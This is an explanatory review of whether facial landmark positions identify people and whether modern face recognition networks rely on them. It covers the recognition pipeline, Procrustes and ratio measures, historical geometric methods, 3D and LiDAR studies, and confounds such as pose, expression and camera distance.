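# Facial Landmark Positions as Identity Cues, and Whether Face Recognition Networks Depend on Them

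## How a face recogniser works and what facial landmarks are

Face recognition uses a computer to identify a person from an image of their face. Facial landmarks are named points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, each with its coordinates in the image or in three-dimensional space. *Face Recognition*, a survey by Sáez Trigueros, Meng and Hartnett (2018), traces the field to two doctoral theses of the early 1970s, in which Kelly and Kanade located landmarks automatically and used the distances between them to tell people apart. Kelly's database held 10 people and Kanade's held 20.

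Present-day recognisers work from pixels rather than from measurements between landmarks. They use landmarks mainly to put the face in a standard position. A neural network, a program whose internal settings are learned from examples, then turns the image into a list of numbers. Nobody programs the network to measure the distance between the eyes, so experiments are needed to find out whether such distances still influence its decisions.

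### From photograph to decision

A recogniser passes each image through a fixed sequence of stages. In *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, a critique calling for the technology's abolition, da Hora (2026) counts what is left after each stage of a typical system. A surveillance frame of about 2 million pixel values yields five landmarks, then an aligned face of 12,544 pixels, then 512 numbers, and finally a single score.

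The detector first finds the face in the frame and draws a box around it. Many current systems use RetinaFace, which also locates five landmarks: the two eye centres, the nose tip and the two mouth corners.

The program then aligns the face by shifting, rotating and scaling the whole image until the five points lie as near as possible to standard positions. All the recognisers tested in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) share one set of target positions on a square of 112 by 112 pixels. In the common version of this template, the eye centres are about 35 pixels apart and the mouth corners are about 41 pixels below them. Few faces fit it exactly. Because the program scales height and width by the same factor, a person whose eyes are far apart relative to the distance between eyes and mouth keeps that proportion, as *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder* (2026)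 notes of a similar procedure. Here, "relative geometry" means what remains of the landmark positions after disregarding the face's place, size and in-plane rotation.

The network then receives the aligned image. For *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian benchmark, the researchers used a fairly typical network, a ResNet-50, which processes the image through about 50 successive layers and outputs a list of 512 numbers called the embedding. No entry in the embedding has an assigned meaning such as "length of nose". Kim, Jain and Liu (2025) write in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* that networks merge all visible cues, including scars, expression and age, into the embedding, which makes it hard to tell which of them contributed to a match. Landmark coordinates do not normally enter the network as numbers, but there are exceptions such as KP-RPE, a method that feeds them into a network's internal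 record of where each patch of the image lies.

To compare two faces, the system compares their embeddings. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the lists a and b entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line divides by the lengths of a and b as vectors, so only their directions matter. The result lies between −1 and 1.

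Suppose embeddings had three entries instead of 512, and a stored photograph of a woman called Anna gave (1, 2, 2) and a new photograph of her gave (2, 1, 2). Both embeddings have length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. The products of matching entries add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so the score is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89. If a photograph of somebody else gave (2, −2, 1), the products would add up to 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, and the score against Anna's stored photograph would be 0.

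A score near 0 for strangers is realistic. In *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) measured average distances between embeddings on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of web photographs. For one ResNet-50, the average distance was 0.290 between images of the same person and 0.996 between images of different people. If distance means one minus the cosine, as is usual, these are scores of about 0.71 and 0.00. The formula for the within-person average includes each image's zero distance from itself, so two different photographs of one person would typically score somewhat below 0.71.

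In the last stage, the system declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold, which developers choose for their own network and purpose. The surveillance system *City Sentinel* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.35. For *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which searches crowds for missing people, the developers chose 0.72 after trials on 200 pairs of images. At that threshold, 93% of declared matches were correct and the system found 81% of the true matches. A score of 0.5 would therefore count as a match in the first system but not in the second. A report that some manipulation lowered a score by 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold and how widely scores ordinarily vary.

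### Verification, identification and training

Verification compares two images to decide whether they show the same person, as when a passport gate checks a traveller's face against the passport photograph. Identification searches a gallery of known people for the person in a new image. The system computes the similarity score between the new image's embedding and every gallery embedding, then ranks the results, as in the experiments of *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026). If the person is certain to be in the gallery, the system can return the top-ranked match. Otherwise, it also needs a threshold so that it can report no match.

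Identification gets harder as the gallery grows, because each added stranger might also score highly. Kim and colleagues showed this with surveillance video and a gallery of 202 people. The correct person ranked first in 62.0% of searches, and in 48.4% after they added 10,000 strangers. Image quality matters at least as much. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that match border photographs to visa photographs, the best systems fail to find the correct person in 0.13% of searches, even with a gallery of 12.4 million.

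A network could also learn to name people directly. Such a classifier has one output for each person on a fixed list, so it cannot correctly identify anyone else. An embedding model has no such list and can compare two images of people who were not in its training data, which nearly all practical uses require.

Developers train embedding models through classification. They attach a classifier that assigns each image to one of the training identities, train it together with the network, and then discard it. *IJCB-AFMFR 2026* (Chettaoui, Ozgur and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which the winner of the larger-data track did this, then compared faces using only the cosines between their embeddings.

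Training gives each person in the data a direction in the embedding space, pulls the embeddings of that person's images towards it, and pushes them away from other people's directions. ArcFace, a widely used training objective, adds a margin to the angle between an image's embedding and its own person's direction, so that images of one person have to cluster more tightly than correct classification alone would require. *Different Defects, Different Effects* (2026) used a margin of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, as part of what is now a standard recipe. The training labels are identities and contain no landmark positions, so any use the network makes of geometry is a by-product of learning to tell people apart.

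### How researchers score a recogniser

A verification system can make two kinds of error. It can reject a genuine pair (two images of one person) or accept an impostor pair (images of two people). A higher threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Researchers therefore fix the false accept rate (FAR) and report the true accept rate (TAR), the share of genuine pairs that the system accepts. At a FAR of 0.01%, the system accepts one impostor pair in 10,000. For identification, researchers often report Rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the right person comes first.

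On IJB-C, a demanding collection of photographs and video frames, the best published network in Kim and colleagues' tables reached a TAR of 97.99% at a FAR of 0.01%. On TinyFace, whose faces average 20 by 16 pixels, the best Rank-1 accuracy was 75.80%.

A stricter threshold makes the same network reject many more genuine pairs. Using the same embeddings throughout, the competition winner that Chettaoui and colleagues tested on IJB-C accepted 95.62% of genuine pairs at a FAR of 0.1%, 92.48% at 0.01% and 87.42% at 0.001%. When an experiment alters landmarks, a small drop in score reverses the decision only on pairs that were just above the threshold, and poor images produce many such pairs. In *UFPR-PEs*, the scores of genuine and impostor pairs hardly overlapped for sharp frontal faces, but overlapped heavily for faces that were in profile, partly hidden or low in resolution.

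### Landmark sets

The five points used for alignment are the smallest set in common use. They mark the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth, but not the outline of the face.

The 68-point set comes from Multi-PIE, a database of face photographs, and the iBUG research group's 300-W collection made it popular. Seventeen of its points run along the jaw from ear to ear. Each eyebrow has five points, each eye six, the nose nine and the lips twenty. Averaging the six points around an eye gives the eye centre used in the five-point set. Other schemes have 98 or 106 points, according to the review *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026).

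Some of these points are better defined than others. *Multiple View Neural Regression of a Facial Shape Model* (2026) separates primary landmarks (eye corners, mouth corners, nose tip) from secondary ones that trace a contour, such as the jaw line and eyebrows, and reports that the primary ones are easier to detect. Two annotators can both find an eye corner, but the position of the sixth jaw point depends on even spacing along the jaw. In *NeoLoc-68* (2026), a study of newborns' faces, researchers converted one denser scheme to 68 points partly by keeping every other jaw point. A difference between two people at such a point may therefore reflect the annotation scheme as well as their jaws.

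Dense meshes cover the whole surface of the face. The software described in Google's *Face landmark detection guide* uses one model to find the face and another to locate 478 points on it in three dimensions. It can work from a single ordinary image, in which case a trained model estimates the depth of each point, since an ordinary photograph contains no depth measurements.

### Feature, spacing, shape and texture

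Features are the parts of a face, such as the eyes, nose and mouth, regardless of their position. Spacing, which psychologists call configuration, is the set of distances between them. Moving a person's eyes closer together in an image editor, without altering either eye, would change only the spacing. Replacing them with another person's eyes, centred on the same points, would change a feature but not the distance between the eye centres.

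Shape is the form of the whole face, including the length of the jaw, the curve of the cheeks and how far the nose projects. Landmarks are a sparse sample of that shape, so two people's faces could match at all five alignment points and still have quite different jaws. Texture is the colour and pattern of the face's surface, such as Anna's freckles, the green of her irises and the darkness of her eyebrows.

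Not all researchers define these cues the same way. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), a study of object-recognition networks, treats colour as a separate cue and counts the contours of small parts as shape. By these definitions, the outline of Anna's eye is shape and its green is colour, so the paper's findings about "texture" cannot be applied to faces without accounting for the difference in definitions.

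### Four claims that are easily confused

The claim that landmark positions carry identity information is about faces and does not involve a recognition network. To test it, researchers would measure how often an algorithm can match people from the landmark coordinates alone. They would need several separate photographs of each person to know whether the differences between people exceed the differences between two pictures of the same person.

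A network's sensitivity to landmark positions is how much its output changes when those positions change. The natural way to measure it is to warp an image, smoothly moving chosen landmarks to new places, and compare the embeddings before and after. Almost any edit will move an embedding a little, so the comparison needs a yardstick. Leroy and colleagues call a network approximately invariant to an alteration if the embedding moves by less than a set fraction of the average distance between images of the same person. A warp also stretches the skin and blurs fine detail, so a careful experiment would include a control distortion of similar strength that leaves the landmarks in place.

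A third possibility is that the embedding stores landmark positions. Researchers could test this by fitting a simple formula that predicts landmark coordinates from embeddings, then trying it on people left out of the fitting. Accurate predictions would show that the positions can be recovered from the embedding, though perhaps only indirectly. For instance, an embedding that recorded sex and age but no facial proportions would still allow a fair guess at some of those proportions. Recoverable information also may not matter for matching, because embeddings may vary so little along the directions that contain it that it barely affects the cosine.

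The strongest claim is that the network relies on landmark positions, meaning that its correct decisions on ordinary images depend on them. Reliance requires that the positions carry identity information and that the network is sensitive to them, but neither condition implies reliance. Suppose a warp lowers the score of a genuine pair from 0.70 to 0.55, and the threshold is 0.35. The network is sensitive to the warp, but it still accepts the pair.

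To measure how much a network relies on a cue, researchers have to remove the cue and count how many correct decisions become wrong. For landmarks, they could warp every face in a test set to the same average positions. Burgert and colleagues applied this principle to objects, and their results show that the cue a network favours in artificial images with conflicting cues may not be the one its ordinary performance depends on. Earlier experiments had combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and networks tended to name the object that supplied the texture. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without fine texture, but only 28% after they destroyed local shape by cutting the image into small patches and shuffling them.

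Suppressing landmark geometry has its own problems. If skin texture alone is enough to recognise most people in a test set, removing the geometry will reduce accuracy only slightly, even for a network that uses geometry whenever texture is poor. The measured reliance therefore depends on the test set as much as on the network. Faces warped to a common layout may also look unlike anything in the training data, in which case some of the lost accuracy comes from that unfamiliarity rather than from the missing geometry.

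## Recognising people from landmark positions alone

Since the 1960s, researchers have tested how well landmark positions alone can identify people. Accuracy has generally been far above chance, but in most tests with very high scores, something other than facial proportions could have helped.

### Turning landmarks into a measure of difference

A useful measure for comparing two sets of landmarks has to ignore everything except their relative geometry. One such measure is the Procrustes distance, the mismatch that remains after shifting, scaling and rotating one set to fit the other as closely as possible.

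Call the landmarks of the first face x₁ to xₖ and those of the second y₁ to yₖ, and shift each set so that its average position is (0, 0). The Procrustes distance d then follows from

d² = min Σ ‖xᵢ − s R yᵢ‖² / Σ ‖xᵢ‖²

Here R is a rotation, s is a scaling factor, and "min" means the smallest value of the sum over all choices of R and s. Dividing by Σ ‖xᵢ‖² keeps the size of the first face from affecting the result. Two faces with the same relative geometry have a distance of 0, and the largest possible distance is 1. Some versions scale both faces to the same size beforehand instead of searching for the best s, which makes little difference for shapes as similar as two human faces.

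Suppose the five alignment landmarks of Anna and another woman, Beth, differ only in how far apart the eyes are. The coordinates are in pixels, measured from the nose tip.

| Landmark | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Eye centre, left of image | (−18, 20) | (−20, 20) |
| Eye centre, right of image | (18, 20) | (20, 20) |
| Nose tip | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Mouth corner, left of image | (−14, −20) | (−14, −20) |
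| Mouth corner, right of image | (14, −20) | (14, −20) |

Both sets already average to (0, 0), and both faces are symmetrical, so no shift or rotation would improve the fit. Only the scaling factor remains. The calculation needs the sum of squared coordinates for each woman and the sum of the products of matching coordinates:

- Anna: 2(18² + 20²) + 2(14² + 20²) = 1,448 + 1,192 = 2,640
- Beth: 2(20² + 20²) + 2(14² + 20²) = 1,600 + 1,192 = 2,792
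- Products: 2(18 × 20 + 20 × 20) + 2(14² + 20²) = 1,520 + 1,192 = 2,712

The best scaling factor is 2,712/2,792, or 0.971, so the fit shrinks Beth's face by about 3%. Putting that into the formula gives

d² = 1 − 2,712² / (2,640 × 2,792) = 0.00216

and d is about 0.046. The fraction is the square of the cosine between the two lists of coordinates, the same measure that recognisers apply to embeddings. The cosine here is 0.999.

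Before the Procrustes fit, Beth's eyes were each 2 pixels further out than Anna's and everything else matched. After the fit, her eyes are 1.4 pixels further out and 0.6 pixels lower than Anna's, and her mouth corners are 0.4 pixels further in and 0.6 pixels higher. The fit spreads a difference in one place over the whole face. This is harmless if only an overall score is needed, but the fitted landmarks no longer show that only the eyes differ.

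Whether 0.046 is enough to tell the women apart depends on how much two photographs of Anna would differ. If every coordinate in both photographs had a random placement error with a standard deviation of one pixel, two photographs of Anna would typically be about 0.07 apart, which is more than the distance between Anna and Beth.

The other common approach is to compute ratios of distances, which also stay the same when the whole face moves, changes size or rotates in the image. Anna's eye separation divided by the height from mouth to eyes is 36/40, or 0.90, and Beth's is 40/40, or 1.00. Mouth width divided by that height is 0.70 for both. Ratios can therefore confine a difference to one measurement, but only if both faces have the same distance in the denominator. Many systems divide everything by the eye separation, because eyes are easy to find. Anna's mouth width is then 0.78 and Beth's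 is 0.70, so Beth appears to have an unusually narrow mouth, although their mouths are equally wide.

### Tests on ordinary photographs

In Bledsoe's system of the 1960s, a human operator marked the landmarks and the computer only compared them. Kelly automated the marking, but the program used body measurements as well as facial ones. According to Kanade's *Picture Processing System by Computer Complex and Recognition of Human Faces* (1973), it took five measurements from a photograph of the whole body, such as height and shoulder width, and five from a close-up of the head, such as head width and the distance between the eyes. It could identify about ten people in standardised photographs. Kanade's impression was that the body measurements contributed more to the identifications, so Kelly's result is weak evidence about recognition from the face alone.

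Kanade's own test used only the face. The subjects were 20 young people, 17 men and 3 women, without glasses or beards. Each was photographed full-face twice, a month apart and in different places. The program scanned each print coarsely to find the main parts of the face, then rescanned the eyes, nose and mouth at full resolution to locate the eye corners, nostrils and mouth corners more exactly. From these points and the outline of the face it computed 16 parameters, mostly ratios of distances and areas. Kanade left out lip thickness and the shape of the mouth, although they are very distinctive, because the program could not measure them consistently.

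Kanade compared two photographs by expressing each parameter in standard deviations from the average and adding up the differences. He tried four variants of the sum. With all 16 parameters, he identified 9 or 10 of the 20 people from the computer's measurements, depending on the variant, and 12 to 15 from measurements made by hand on enlarged prints with a millimetre scale. Guessing would identify one. After he dropped the three least repeatable parameters from each set, the best result was 15 for both the computer's measurements and those made by hand.

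The best result of 75% is somewhat inflated, because Kanade judged repeatability on all 40 photographs, including those in the test, and because 15 out of 20 was the highest of several scores. The sample is also so small that a method with a true success rate anywhere between about 50% and 90% could plausibly get the same score.

Kanade also tested each parameter separately by ranking the other 39 photographs by closeness on that parameter. On average, the second photograph of the same person ranked about 13th with hand measurements and 14th with the computer's. It would have ranked 20th if the parameter carried no identity information. Each parameter is therefore a weak clue, and identification rates near 75% come from combining many of them.

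Brunelli and Poggio, in *Face Recognition through Geometrical Features*, built a similar system and tested it on 47 people, with four frontal photographs of each. Two came from a single session and the others from weeks later, under partly controlled lighting. The program found the eyes by searching for patches that resembled a picture of one researcher's eyes. It then rescaled the face so that the eyes were 55 pixels apart and measured 22 features, including the height and thickness of the eyebrows, the width of the nose, the size of the mouth, the breadth of the jaw and cheekbones, and eleven radii that trace the chin. These measurements are all geometric, but many describe the size of features or the outline of the face, which the five alignment landmarks would not capture.

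These measurements were not very stable, since their variance between people was only two to three times their variance between photographs of the same person. Averaging several reference photographs of each person improved identification, as expected if measurement noise caused much of the error. Identification got steadily worse as more people were added to the gallery.

In *Face recognition: features versus templates*, Brunelli and Poggio (1993) reported that the same project also compared the geometric method with its main alternative, template matching, which compares patches of two images almost pixel by pixel. The geometric method correctly identified about 90% of the test photographs, and template matching identified all of them. Both methods were tested on a common database, so this is better evidence than a comparison of scores from separate papers. It shows that facial geometry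 can identify most people in a small, cooperative group, but also that the geometric measurements left out useful information in the pixels.

Cox, Ghosn and Yianilos (1996), in *Feature-Based Face Recognition Using Mixture-Distance*, studied how to weight the measurements. Cox and Yianilos explain in their patent, *Pattern recognition by unsupervised metric learning*, that a good system would give most weight to proportions that vary a lot between people but little between photographs of the same person. Estimating the variation within one person takes several photographs of each person, and a police or passport database may hold only one. They therefore estimate the weights from the variation between people, first sorting the faces into clusters of similar ones and then working out how the measurements vary together within each cluster. They acknowledge that this weighting would largely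 ignore a proportion that differs greatly between people but never changes within one person, even though such a proportion would be ideal for identification.

Their 30 measurements were distances between points that people had marked by hand, averaged over the two sides of the face where possible and divided by the distance between the irises. Using these distances and no texture, the method identified 92 of 95 query images (97%) in a test against 195 images from several sources. But marking the points by hand avoided the errors an automatic landmark detector would make, and the inventors chose one setting by looking at the query images, which they concede "allows a form of training on the test set". Adjusting that setting separately for each test changed the results by only one or two percentage points, so the tuning probably does not account for much of the 97%.

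Shi, Samal and Marx (2006), in *How effective are landmarks and their geometry for face recognition?*, examined both the Procrustes distance and ratios. The ordinary Procrustes distance weights a one-pixel mismatch equally wherever it occurs and treats each landmark as separate evidence. But landmarks move together when somebody smiles, for example, both mouth corners shift, and the distance counts the smile twice. Shi and colleagues refined the distance to account for these correlations. They also reduced a large set of ratios to 20 using the symmetry of the face and principal component analysis, a statistical method for removing redundancy.

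They used two standard collections, the well-controlled AR photographs to check how reliable the landmarks were and the larger FERET collection to test recognition. The best method they tried for comparing two lists of ratios was a version of the cosine that gives different weights to different components. They judged the methods by how much of the gallery they could rule out using landmarks, and found that geometry worked very well despite changes of expression and ageing. They therefore suggest using it, alone or with other methods, to narrow the search beforehand. Brunelli and Poggio had similarly suggested using geometry for small databases or as a first screening step.

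### Geometry in three dimensions

A frontal photograph doesn't show how far the nose projects or how deep the eyes are set. Three-dimensional landmarks include this depth, and Sáez Trigueros and colleagues say this is why geometric methods have worked better in 3D than in 2D.

*Subject Identification Across Large Expression Variations Using 3D Facial Landmarks* (Jannat, Fabiano and colleagues, 2020) reports the highest scores. The study used three databases of moving 3D scans, in which 101, 41 and 140 people show emotions such as disgust, pain and surprise. Software fitted 83 landmarks to each scan, giving 249 coordinates. The researchers trained three standard kinds of classifier to identify the person from these coordinates. Accuracy was between 99.8% and 100% for every classifier on every database.

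The classifiers received purely geometric data, with no colour or texture, but the coordinates contained more than facial proportions. The only alignment step was to shift each set of landmarks to a common centre, so the data still included the size of the head and the direction it faced. Head size differs between people, but it is not part of relative geometry and cannot be determined from an ordinary photograph.

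A bigger concern is that the training and test scans came from different parts of the same recordings. Jannat and colleagues kept neighbouring frames on the same side of the split, but a person who held their head at a slight angle throughout a recording would still be recognisable by that angle. The 41-person database held 367,474 frames, roughly 9,000 per person, so the classifiers had many examples from which to learn such habits.

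Another result fits this suspicion but does not prove it. When Jannat and colleagues kept only the landmarks in one quarter of the face, between 17 and 23 points, one classifier still correctly identified the person in 99.7% of that database's scans. Another dropped to 87.5% on the quarter with the fewest points. The experiment shows that a classifier can recognise known people through large changes of expression within a recording, but not how well 3D landmarks would identify them on another day.

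Trãn, Hassner and colleagues (2016), in *Regressing Robust and Discriminative 3D Morphable Models*, instead estimated 3D shape from ordinary photographs. They used a 3D morphable model, a statistical model that generates faces from separate sets of numbers for shape and texture. A network estimates 99 of each from a photograph, and the system compares two faces by the cosine between their numbers. Leaving out the texture numbers tests recognition by shape.

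On LFW, where half the pairs are genuine and guessing would score 50%, accuracy was 90.5% with shape alone, 90.6% with texture alone and 92.4% with both. AugNet, an ordinary image-based recogniser, scored 98.1%. The gap was wider when the system could accept only 1% of impostor pairs. It then accepted 58% of genuine pairs using shape alone, compared with 94% for AugNet. On IJB-A, a harder collection with many side views, the right person came first in 72% of searches using shape, 71% using texture, 76% using both and 91% using AugNet.

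These figures are hard to take as evidence about geometry alone, because the network that produced the shape numbers took all the pixels as input. Trãn and colleagues started with a face recognition network and retrained it on about 500,000 photographs of some 10,000 people, using the same target numbers for every photograph of a given person. The network could therefore use any visible cue to identity, including skin and eyebrows, to predict the shape numbers.

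Two other results in the paper suggest that this happened to some extent. An older method, which adjusts the same kind of model until its rendering resembles the photograph, reached only 66% on LFW from shape alone. Trãn and colleagues also compared their network's shapes with accurate scans of 53 people. The average error was 1.57 mm, only about a sixth lower than the 1.88 mm from assuming the average face for everyone, yet the shapes supported fairly good recognition. The shapes may only partly measure the face, and may work partly as a consistent label for the person.

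### Faces in laser scans

Laser scanners avoid this problem because they measure distance directly and record no colour or surface pattern. In *Face in the Beam*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked whether the scanners on cars (LiDAR), which time the return of laser pulses, could reveal who a pedestrian is. The scanner they used records distance in steps of 5 mm and captures far fewer points on a face than a dedicated 3D scanner would. These points are a rough sample of the face's whole surface. They are not landmarks, because no point corresponds to the eye corner or any other named place.

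The researchers scanned 18 people at distances of 0.6 to 1 metre and tried to match the scans to ordinary photographs. A network first filled in the gaps between the laser points to make a complete depth image. A second network, which began as a copy of a photo-based recogniser, learned to turn depth images into embeddings close to those of photographs of the same person.

The training data included nothing from ten of the 18 people. When the researchers combined the evidence from several scans and photographs, the right person was among the first ten candidates in roughly a quarter of searches for these ten people. This is well above chance, since the gallery also contained photographs of many other people. Results varied widely between individuals: two of the ten appeared among the first ten candidates every time, and five never did.

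With only ten people, Yang and colleagues could not vary conditions systematically, so they also simulated scans of 500 people. The correct match came first in about 21% of searches, and in up to 30.5% when they combined evidence, compared with 0.2% for guessing. Identification became steadily easier as the number of laser points on the face rose from 1,000 to 3,000, with smaller gains towards the top of that range. Enlarging the gallery from 100 people to 500 made identification harder. Filling the gaps by copying the nearest measured depth worked about as well as using the network, so the identity information does not seem to come from details the network added.

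The simulated faces have part of the same problem as Trãn and colleagues' shapes. Yang and colleagues had no laser scans of these 500 people, so they used software to reconstruct each face in 3D from a photograph and then simulated a laser scan of the result. If skin or eyebrows influence the reconstructed shape, the simulated scans contain more identity information than real ones would. The researchers did exclude the photograph used for each reconstruction from the gallery, so the system could not match an image to itself.

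The scans of real people don't have this flaw, and they are probably the cleanest evidence here that a network's embedding can capture identity from surface geometry alone. But the task is hard, because the network has to match an untextured surface to textured photographs. A low score could therefore mean that the sparse scan contains little identity information, or that the network handles the difference between the two kinds of image poorly.

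### How small galleries and controlled photographs raise the scores

Accuracy can fall sharply as the gallery grows. Suppose that each stranger, independently, has a 1% chance of being a closer match than the right person. With 19 strangers, as in Kanade's test, the probability that the right person comes first is 0.99¹⁹, or 83%. With 499 strangers, it is 0.99⁴⁹⁹, or less than 1%. Real accuracy falls more slowly, because people with distinctive faces remain easy to find in a large gallery. Still, 75% or 90% accuracy among a few dozen people is weak evidence of how well a method would do among thousands. Many papers in the early 1990s had this limitation, reporting more than 95% on fewer than 50 people.

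Controlled photographs also help, because they reduce the differences between two pictures of the same person without reducing the differences between people. Kanade asked his subjects to face the camera, as did Brunelli and Poggio. This limits the changes in landmark positions caused by pose and camera distance, which can be as large as the differences between individuals. Photographs taken minutes apart, like some of Brunelli and Poggio's, also share the hairstyle, the lighting and often the expression. Controlled conditions helped other methods of the time too. Gross, Shi and Cohn (2001) note in *Quo vadis Face Recognition?* that many systems exceeded 90% under controlled conditions, but that the effect of pose, lighting, expression and the passage of time in the field was poorly understood.

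Some scores were also higher because methods were developed and tested on overlapping data. Cox and Yianilos describe early work on the outline of the face in profile, another purely geometric cue, which claimed recognition rates of almost 100% but did not keep training and test images apart. Later work that separated them still reported 96% on 112 people.

### Why image-based methods took over

Geometric methods needed accurate landmarks, and for decades automatic detectors were too unreliable to supply them. These methods also discarded most of the image. Sixteen ratios or 22 measurements cannot record a scar, the colour of the eyes or the shape of the upper lip. Template matching kept this information, and so did the "eigenface" methods that became popular in the 1990s, which describe a face as a weighted sum of standard face-like images and compare the weights.

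Using geometry, Brunelli and Poggio could store a face in as little as 22 bytes and compare two faces very quickly. These advantages mattered less as computers improved, while geometry fell further behind other methods in accuracy. According to Sáez Trigueros and colleagues, the best method before deep learning that used the whole face region reached 92.4% on LFW. Neural networks then did much better by learning from very large collections of web photographs which image properties distinguish people despite changes in pose, lighting and age. With a fixed list of distances, more data can only improve the weights given to the same few numbers.

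Landmarks remained in use for locating the parts of the face to compare. In elastic bunch graph matching, which Sáez Trigueros and colleagues describe as very popular, the program places a net of points on the face and records the local image pattern around each one. It then compares two faces mainly by those patterns. Today's recognisers use fewer landmarks, and usually only for alignment.

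## What else moves landmarks, and what alignment removes

A landmark measurement helps identify people only if it varies more between people than between photographs of the same person. Pose, expression, camera distance and errors in placing the landmarks add to the variation between photographs of the same person. Alignment corrects the face's position, size and in-plane rotation but leaves most of the other variation in the image.

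### Variation between people and within one person

The usefulness of a measurement depends on its variance (the square of the standard deviation) between people, divided by its variance between photographs of the same person. Take eye separation divided by the height from mouth to eyes, which was 0.90 for Anna and 1.00 for Beth. Assume for illustration that people's true values have a standard deviation of 0.06, and that photographs of one person scatter around her true value with a standard deviation of 0.03. The ratio is then

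0.06² / 0.03² = 4

This ratio is somewhat better than the two to three that Brunelli and Poggio found for their measurements, but the measurement is still weak on its own. If the values follow a normal distribution, a system that accepts two photographs as the same person whenever their values differ by less than 0.05 will accept 76% of genuine pairs but also 40% of impostor pairs. If the values varied as much between photographs of one person as they do between people, the ratio would be 1, and the system would accept 44% of genuine pairs and 32% of impostor pairs.

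The distances between facial features vary less between real people than many experiments have implied. In *Interattribute Distances do not Represent the Identity of Real World Faces*, Taschereau-Dumouchel, Rossion and colleagues (2010) used 515 photographs to estimate how much identity information these distances contain. They concluded that earlier psychological studies had used faces that exaggerated this information by 376%. Some measurements hardly differ between people. In *Focus distance estimation from photographed faces*, Healy and Stephan (2023) report that the length of the eye opening, roughly 30 mm, has a standard deviation of only 1.2 mm. They treat it as the same for everybody so that they can estimate how far away the camera was.

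### Pose and expression

When the head turns, horizontal distances in a photograph shrink in proportion to the cosine of the angle, and points that stick out shift sideways. At 10 degrees, the eye separation shrinks by 1.5%, but a nose tip that projects 30 mm in front of the eyes moves about 5 mm sideways relative to them. That is nearly 3 pixels on the standard 112-pixel template, which is more than the 2 pixels by which each of Beth's eyes was further out than Anna's.

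In *Facial anthropometry as an evidential tool in forensic image comparison*, Kleinberg (2008) photographed five volunteers at every 10 degrees from full face to profile. Proportions that combined a horizontal line with a line down to the mouth changed most with angle, while those between vertical and diagonal lines changed less. The pattern was similar in all five people, so a model could in principle use the angle to convert measurements back to their full-face values, but it would have to estimate the angle from the same photograph.

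Expression moves the landmarks on the face itself. If a smile widened Anna's mouth by a seventh, each mouth corner would move 2 pixels, which again equals the difference between her eye positions and Beth's. Speaking lowers the jaw and the lower lip, and raising the eyebrows moves ten of the 68 landmarks.

### Errors in placing landmarks

When two people mark landmarks on the same photograph, their points typically differ by about 3% of the eye separation, according to earlier work that Bas and Smith (2017) cite in *What does 2D geometric information really tell us about 3D face shape?* Automatic detectors did worse in a 2016 benchmark they also cite, where the best average error was under 4.5% for only half of the images.

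On Anna's face, 3% is about one pixel. A random disagreement of that size at every landmark would give a Procrustes distance of about 0.04, nearly as large as the distance between Anna and Beth. Averaging several photographs reduces these random errors but not a systematic change, such as one person always photographing herself at arm's length.

### Camera distance

A camera close to a face enlarges the nearest parts the most, because a feature's size in the image is proportional to its real size divided by its distance from the camera. The ears are roughly 10 cm further back than the eyes, so from 61 cm the width between the ears, relative to the eye separation, is 61/71, or 86%, of what it would be from very far away. From 488 cm, it is 488/498, or 98%. Moving the camera back from 61 cm to 488 cm therefore makes the head look about 14% wider relative to the eye separation. As Healy and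 Stephan note, distance alone determines this distortion when the head is in the centre of the picture. Zooming in from the same spot changes only the size of the face in the picture.

Bas and Smith measured the effect on a collection of 53 people photographed from several distances, with 55 hand-marked landmarks on each image. After a Procrustes fit, the landmarks of the same person at 61 cm and 488 cm differed by an average of 3.11% of the eye separation. Each person's landmarks differed less from those of their closest match among the other 52 people, by an average of 2.86% when both were photographed at 61 cm and 2.83% when both were at 488 cm. A larger collection would probably contain even closer matches.

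The comparison is with each person's nearest lookalike, so it does not mean that two typical strangers look more alike than two photographs of one person. All three averages also include errors in marking the landmarks, which can be about as large as the differences. The two camera distances are also very different, roughly those of a selfie and a camera across a room.

Simulations avoid the marking errors. Bas and Smith projected 70 landmarks from ten 3D face scans into images and compared their positions with those seen from very far away. The difference fell below 1% of the distance between the eyes when the camera was about 2.5 m away. *The Critical Photographic Variables Contributing to Skull-Face Superimposition Methods* (2024), a forensic review, similarly reports the greatest sensitivity to camera distance at under 3 m. Camera distance is therefore mainly a problem for selfies and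 other close-ups.

Landmarks alone are not enough to determine how far away the camera was. Bas and Smith took landmarks seen from 30 cm and fitted a 3D morphable model to them on the false assumption that the camera was 120 cm away. The fitted landmarks missed the originals by 0.26% of the eye separation, compared with 0.21% when the assumed distance was correct. But the reconstructed surface was on average 13 mm from the true one, compared with 7 mm at the correct distance. A different face at a different distance can therefore produce practically the same landmarks. When the distance was estimated from the landmarks alone, the average error was 42%.

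This ambiguity makes recognition much harder. Bas and Smith matched the 53 people across the two distances using shapes fitted to their landmarks. The probability that a genuine pair scored higher than an impostor pair was 0.69 when the program did not know the distances and 0.89 when it did, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Trãn and colleagues' network, which estimates shape from all the pixels, reached 0.87. So landmark geometry contains a good deal of identity information, but much of it is unusable unless the system knows the camera distance.

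Forensic examiners can sometimes estimate the distance from the camera to the face. Healy and Stephan estimated it from the length of the eye opening, the focal length of the lens and the pixel size of the sensor. Their average error was 12% on photographs taken with high-quality cameras at 1 to 10 m. Recognition networks are usually trained on web photographs, which often lack the focal length and pixel size.

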